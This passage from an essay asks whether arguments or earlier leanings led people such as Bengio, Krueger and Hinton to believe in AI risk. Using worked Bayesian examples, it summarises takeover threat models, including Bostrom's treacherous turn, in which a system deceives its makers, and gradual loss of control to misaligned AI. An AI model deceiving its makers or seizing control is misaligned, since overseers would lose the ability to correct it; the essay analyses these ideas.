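| Karnofsky | Thought the subject deserved attention | *Superintelligence* | Experts had no good reply | About eight years | AI researchers, friends in EA | Posts from 2010 and 2012 |
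| Podcast listener | Thought AI was far off | The Most Important Century | None | Not stated | Ezra Klein | None |
| Bengio | "Science fiction" | *Human Compatible* | Human-level AI could be near | Over three years | Russell, Hinton | A 2018 interview, a 2019 debate |
| Lossfunk founder | Uncertain | *If Anyone Builds It* | Intelligence doesn't bring good goals | None apparent | None named | An essay written on finishing |
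| dvd | Thought it far-fetched | *If Anyone Builds It* | Nobody knows where the threshold is | None, but only partly persuaded | The book's writers, who seemed sincere | A review written soon after |
| Hyvärinen | Thought the fear naive | *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* | Accepted that alignment is hard | Never convinced | Friends in EA | Group chat messages |
| Krueger | Pessimistic about society | None (an online course) | Deep learning worked | About five years | A fan of Ray Kurzweil | An email written after he entered the field |
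| Hinton | Thought brains were better | None | Digital minds may be better | Unclear | Possibly a colleague | Interviews from 2023 |

Karnofsky and Bengio both left dated statements of their earlier doubts, but neither says that a step in a book's argument removed them. Tallinn, Muehlhauser and the Lossfunk founder do name a step, but their accounts come with no earlier statement rejecting it. None of these thirteen people provides the clearest case of conversion by argument, which would be someone who had publicly denied, for example, that a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal, and then changed their mind while reading Bostrom.

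Other people appear in nearly every row. The two exceptions don't name anyone, which is weak evidence that nobody influenced them.

### Readers who resisted, checked and paid

The main evidence that arguments changed people's minds comes from those who had leaned the other way, such as Bengio and Tobes, because a taste for the idea can't easily explain why they accepted it. Tallinn and the Lossfunk founder also describe checking the argument or dropping an objection to it, and Tallinn was able to fix a gap that Karnofsky found in his version.

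Some of them made sacrifices or faced difficulties because of their new belief. Muehlhauser left his job and moved to another city. Bengio had to consider that his life's work might be destructive. Krueger recalls that almost every researcher he talked to about the danger at first mocked him or called him crazy.

A less dramatic drawback is having to hold a belief you would rather not hold. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* describes this discomfort. Its writer would feel more at peace if the most valuable work were more varied. They find a movement with many kinds of people and projects more fun than one that funnels its most talented members into a few activities, and they worry that the focus on AI could be badly mistaken. Yet they concede that it "might just be a fact about the world" that AI safety matters most by a substantial amount. Since they would prefer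 this conclusion to be false, wishful thinking is a poor explanation of why they take it seriously.

The sacrifices people make for a belief are better evidence of their sincerity than of what convinced them, because people usually make them after they have been convinced. Sacrifices can also come with rewards. Muehlhauser ended up running an institute he admired, and Hyvärinen thought she would be better off if she could make herself believe.

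### Readers who agreed at once

The first reason to think these texts confirmed an earlier leaning is that many people agreed quickly, and someone who agrees with an argument on first hearing it was probably already close to accepting its conclusion. Most of Hyvärinen's friends seem to have needed little persuading, and Adam Kaufman and the reader with the Goodreads log had been inclined towards something like the conclusion since they were young.

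The same texts did not persuade other, equally able readers. Hyvärinen read both books, took a course and wanted to be convinced. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project understood the case for worry but hardly changed their estimates. If the argument alone determined what readers believed, people who understood it equally well should have ended up with more similar views.

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Hyvärinen could not identify what made her different from her friends, but she suspects it is intuition. She noticed that learning the practical side of AI did not seem to move believers away from AI safety. She also remarks that it takes more words to describe a long process of trial and error than to say that you read something and it convinced you. Converts' stories are therefore easier to write, which gives them another advantage in a collection of accounts.

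However, an argument can have the same force for everyone and still convince only some of them. Suppose that a reader treats the argument as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the argument

Suppose the argument has a strength of 4 for every reader, meaning that it multiplies their odds by 4. Someone who starts at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, which become 4 to 99, or about 4 per cent. Someone who starts at 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4, which become even, or 50 per cent. The second reader changes career and the first does nothing, although both gave the argument the same weight.

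In this example, it took both the argument and the earlier leaning to convince the second reader, so it makes no sense to ask which one did. We can still ask where the leaning came from. One person might start at 20 per cent because they have thought about how humans treated less capable species, and another because they loved films about robots.

### When the original argument changes

If people hold a belief because of an argument, the belief should change when the argument turns out to be flawed. AI risk is a natural test of this, because researchers who took the subject seriously later criticised important parts of *Superintelligence*.

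Tom Adamczewski, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, examined the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He found that Bostrom's argument depends on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in what one AI system can do. Without a jump, a single system is unlikely to get far enough ahead of its rivals to take over. People could also learn from trial and error, and weaker systems would probably try to deceive their makers and get caught, which would spoil the treacherous turn.

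Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later expected more gradual progress than Bostrom had, but still worried about alignment. In their version, companies deploy misaligned AI widely across the economy, and human values slowly lose their influence on the future. The gap that matters is between AIs and humans rather than between one AI and the rest. Others worried that someone would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski considered these dangers rarely existential, and noted that nobody had argued for them in as much detail as Bostrom had for his.

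Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, criticised the older arguments in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He expected capabilities to grow gradually, which would give people smaller versions of the problem to practise on. He also questioned the intelligence explosion, because improving an AI involves many different tasks, and a system that becomes very good at one, such as writing code, won't necessarily speed up the whole process.

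Garfinkel's most original objection concerns goals. A cleaning robot becomes more capable partly by learning what its owner wants cleaned, and a thermostat by getting better at keeping the right temperature. If capability and good behaviour usually improve together, we should be suspicious of a story in which a machine becomes superhumanly capable while its goals stay badly wrong, even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

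Adamczewski thanks Garfinkel for his help and credits him with many of the ideas in the essay, so their verdicts on Bostrom are not independent.

One listener who summarised the interview online also gave his own estimates of the chance that a takeoff lasting less than six months would happen this century. He thought he had probably put it at 50 per cent straight after reading *Superintelligence*. He put it at 10 to 30 per cent before the interview and 5 to 20 per cent after it. Although the arguments had changed his estimate, he still found it plausible that more advanced technology could exploit human limitations and cause terrible outcomes, including extinction.

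That combination can be reasonable. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent if there is a fast takeoff and 10 per cent if there isn't. If he thinks a fast takeoff is 50 per cent likely, his overall estimate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 per cent. If he then lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to 10 per cent, his overall estimate becomes 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 per cent. His worry should fall by about half but not disappear.

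A reader might also have had several reasons from the start. Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six serious arguments that he had previously taken for aspects of a single idea. He pointed out that they overlap, but that a person could believe any one of them without the others. Someone who accepted four of the six could stop believing one and remain fairly worried.

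But a person who was always going to worry about AI could say the same things. They might drop the argument about a sudden jump, adopt the one about gradual loss of control, and stay just as worried because their belief never depended on the arguments. One reader of Adamczewski's essay said their main motivation was that AI will have a large impact, so it is worth making sure the impact is good. None of the criticisms applies to that reason. This may make it a sturdy reason, but if a belief is based on it, we can't learn much about whether the believer responds to criticism.

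To separate the two cases, it would help to know how worried a person was after losing the old reason and before finding the new one. Someone who followed the argument should have become less worried in between, even if the worry later returned. AI Impacts' bibliography lists Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" under March 2019 and Ngo's own longer case under September 2020. If someone in 2016 stopped expecting a sudden jump and their estimate never moved, they can't have been relying on either essay. They could have heard the ideas earlier in conversation, though. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suspected that people had already discussed it at length in private documents.

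The new argument should also change what the person expects and does. In Bostrom's version, the crucial moment could come without warning, and one project could determine the outcome. In Christiano and Grace's, there may be years when AI is visibly flawed but too useful to switch off. People who had moved from one to the other would probably watch for different signs and favour different policies. If someone's risk estimate, expected dates and plans all stay the same, the new argument has changed how they explain their belief more than it has changed the belief itself.

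A third check would be to give the newer argument to people who had never met the older one. If it worries them too, it can support the belief by itself. If it persuades only people who were already worried, they are probably using it to replace the older argument for a belief they already held. Garfinkel raised the related concern that people took years to notice the problems with the classic arguments, so they should doubt their ability to judge the new ones.

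One defence of the classic arguments is that they were correct but incomplete, and that readers took them too literally. On this view, the newer arguments keep orthogonality and instrumental convergence and add further premises, so readers had no reason to abandon their belief in AI risk. This is plausible, but it also means that the newer arguments are not a fully independent check on the older ones.

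The shift across the whole field doesn't show how any one person's views changed. Another commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that people who feared misuse had surely existed in 2010 and that more of them now belonged to the community, which would change the average argument without anyone having to change their mind. The forum discussion of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* raises the possibility that readers had misunderstood the early writers, or that the writers had only changed their emphasis. A participant thought that some other explanations of the shift would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

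Some people never relied on any of these arguments. When one forum member asked people in EA why they considered AI such a large risk, one of the first answers was often that many smart people were very worried about it. We should expect a belief held for this reason to survive any criticism of Bostrom but to weaken if those people stopped worrying.

### Two researchers who may not have needed a book

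Krueger says he was, as far as he knows, the second person to enter AI research largely because he feared human extinction. He began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out.

His account begins at Reed College in 2007, where a fan of the futurist Ray Kurzweil convinced him that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. Until then he had thought AI was pure science fiction. He then took every related course he could find, concluded that nobody had any idea how to build real AI, and assumed that it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime.

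Meanwhile he was losing faith in society. Economists had once expected a 15-hour working week, but some people were still overworked while others starved. He blamed competition, which he thought could also drive people to gradually replace themselves with AI. So he had a reason to expect disaster even if no AI sought power.

In late 2012, while recovering from a minor heartbreak, he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks, which a professor had told him three years earlier didn't work. He saw them recognising images and generating rambling text with plausible invented words, and he cut his estimate of how far off real AI was from a century or more to a couple of decades. He decided in a single afternoon he had to join a deep learning group.

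Krueger credits no canonical text with his worry, though he had some contact with the ideas in them. He knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were making similar arguments, and he thought the arguments were pretty good, but they never quite persuaded him that a superintelligent AI would necessarily want to take over. He had also heard about Kurzweil's ideas from a friend. His worry became urgent because of evidence that the technology worked.

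One email supports part of this. After *Superintelligence* set off a public argument, Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, sent their research group an article criticising an open letter about AI risk. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely, and that political change was an even bigger priority than research because competition rewards short-term gains. He now remembers having the same concern about competition when he was a student. But he wrote the email after the book came out, so it can't prove that he held the view before then.

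*Superintelligence* mattered to Krueger because it got other researchers to discuss AI risk. He thinks they would happily have kept ignoring the subject if they had not felt obliged to defend themselves in public. His email started a thread of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. A book can thus have a large effect on someone who already agrees with it by drawing other people into a debate with them.

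Hinton, who taught the course that alarmed Krueger, was not alarmed himself for another decade. He told Lazarus in a Spectator interview that he had believed brains were better for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on artificial neural networks. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly changed" his mind a few months earlier. He had come to think that the mathematical method behind modern AI, which he had helped develop 37 years before, might be better than whatever the brain does.

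Hinton's explanation has stayed fairly consistent. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reported in 2023 that Hinton was leaving Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about humans and digital intelligence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* gives his reasons as rapid progress in language models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, and the ability of digital systems to scale. In a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he again dates his nervousness to the beginning of 2023 and attributes it to the superiority of digital intelligence.

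Hinton did not need a book to give him the basic idea. Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Hinton had lacked a reason to think that machines could overtake brains until he found one in the machines themselves.

Other people may still have helped persuade him. One online summary of a talk by Hinton credits a "Roger Gross", presumably his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, with convincing him that the risks of superintelligent AI were serious. Hinton had also spent nine years in a field where Bostrom's book had made the danger a familiar topic. He doesn't mention the book in these explanations, but the view he adopted in 2023 was easier to adopt and express because others had been defending it.

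Krueger's and Hinton's stories are both mainly about how capable AI could become and how soon. They are good evidence that a person can come to believe Carlsmith's first premise without reading a book. They give less information about how either man came to think such systems would act against people.

### A thousand readers

Krueger was worried before *Superintelligence* existed, so it can't have converted him. Most collections of accounts include an unknown number of people who would have become worried without the book or essay they credit. An invented example shows how to count them, and why it is a mistake to ask only whether converts had earlier leanings.

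A thousand people choose to read a book on AI risk. Three hundred already lean towards its conclusion, perhaps because they have been interested in futurism since their teens, and the other 700 don't. A year later, half of the first group and a tenth of the second are seriously worried. We also know how many would have been worried by then without the book, which we could never know in real life.

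| Earlier leaning | Readers | Worried a year later | Would have been worried anyway | Difference the book made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 300 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| No | 700 | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 67 | 153 |

Of the 220 worried readers, 150 (68 per cent) had an earlier leaning, a teenage interest in futurism. The book changed the outcome for 153 of the 220, and more than half of those 153 had the leaning. A sceptic who interviewed all 220 would therefore be wrong to conclude, from how common the leaning was, that the book only told people what they wanted to hear.

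The book deserves less credit for the worry of readers who already had the leaning. Among worried readers without it, 63 of 70 (90%) became worried only because of the book. Among those with it, the figure is 90 of 150 (60%), because some of them would have reached the same view through a podcast or a friend.

The share of converts who already had the leaning also depends on who reads the book. Someone might give it to a thousand people at random, of whom only 50 have the leaning. If each kind of reader responds as before, half of the 50 (25 people) and a tenth of the other 950 (95 people) become worried. Now 79 per cent of the worried readers had no earlier leaning, although the book is no more persuasive to either kind of reader than it was before.

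The picture is distorted further if some worried readers are more likely than others to write about the change. If one in five of the original worried readers with an earlier leaning publishes an account, but only one in ten of those without, there will be 30 accounts from the first group and 7 from the second. Earlier leanings would then appear in 81 per cent of the 37 accounts, and none of the accounts would come from the 780 people who read the book and carried on as before.

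### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

If you believe it is ten past four because you looked at a clock, and then you learn that the clock has stopped, you have lost your reason for the belief, but it may still be ten past four. It makes sense to look at another clock.

Learning that someone came to believe in AI risk because of a friend, a religious childhood or a love of science fiction can remove a reason for agreeing with them, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe. Whether machines with faulty goals would seek power depends on the machines, not on how anyone came to believe they would. Muehlhauser was right to object that the story about his lost faith did not address the evidence.

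The origin of someone's belief matters more when you can't check the argument yourself and have to rely on their judgement. You need to know whether they would have rejected a bad argument. A careful reader might accept 60 per cent of sound arguments on a subject and 20 per cent of unsound ones. When this reader accepts an argument, the odds that it is sound go up by a factor of 60/20, or 3. An enthusiast who accepts 95 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the unsound ones raises the odds by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. Ten such enthusiasts, even if they decided independently, would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the one careful reader does.

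The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the risk. If researchers avoid painful thoughts about their own work, as Bengio says, his years of calm were weak evidence that the danger was remote, and his eventual alarm is stronger evidence because he had reasons to resist it. Hinton's career also gave him reasons to think well of AI. He told Lazarus that he left Google partly to avoid censoring himself, and that even his praise of the company would be more credible from outside it.

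An earlier leaning makes a person's verdict on an argument weaker evidence, but the rest of what they say can still be useful. An enthusiast can report accurately what a system did in a test, and a reader can check the report. Enthusiasts may also know the subject better than anyone else, because they cared enough to study it. Their agreement that the argument works should count for less, and for less still if they all read the same book, belonged to the same group or learned the argument from each other.
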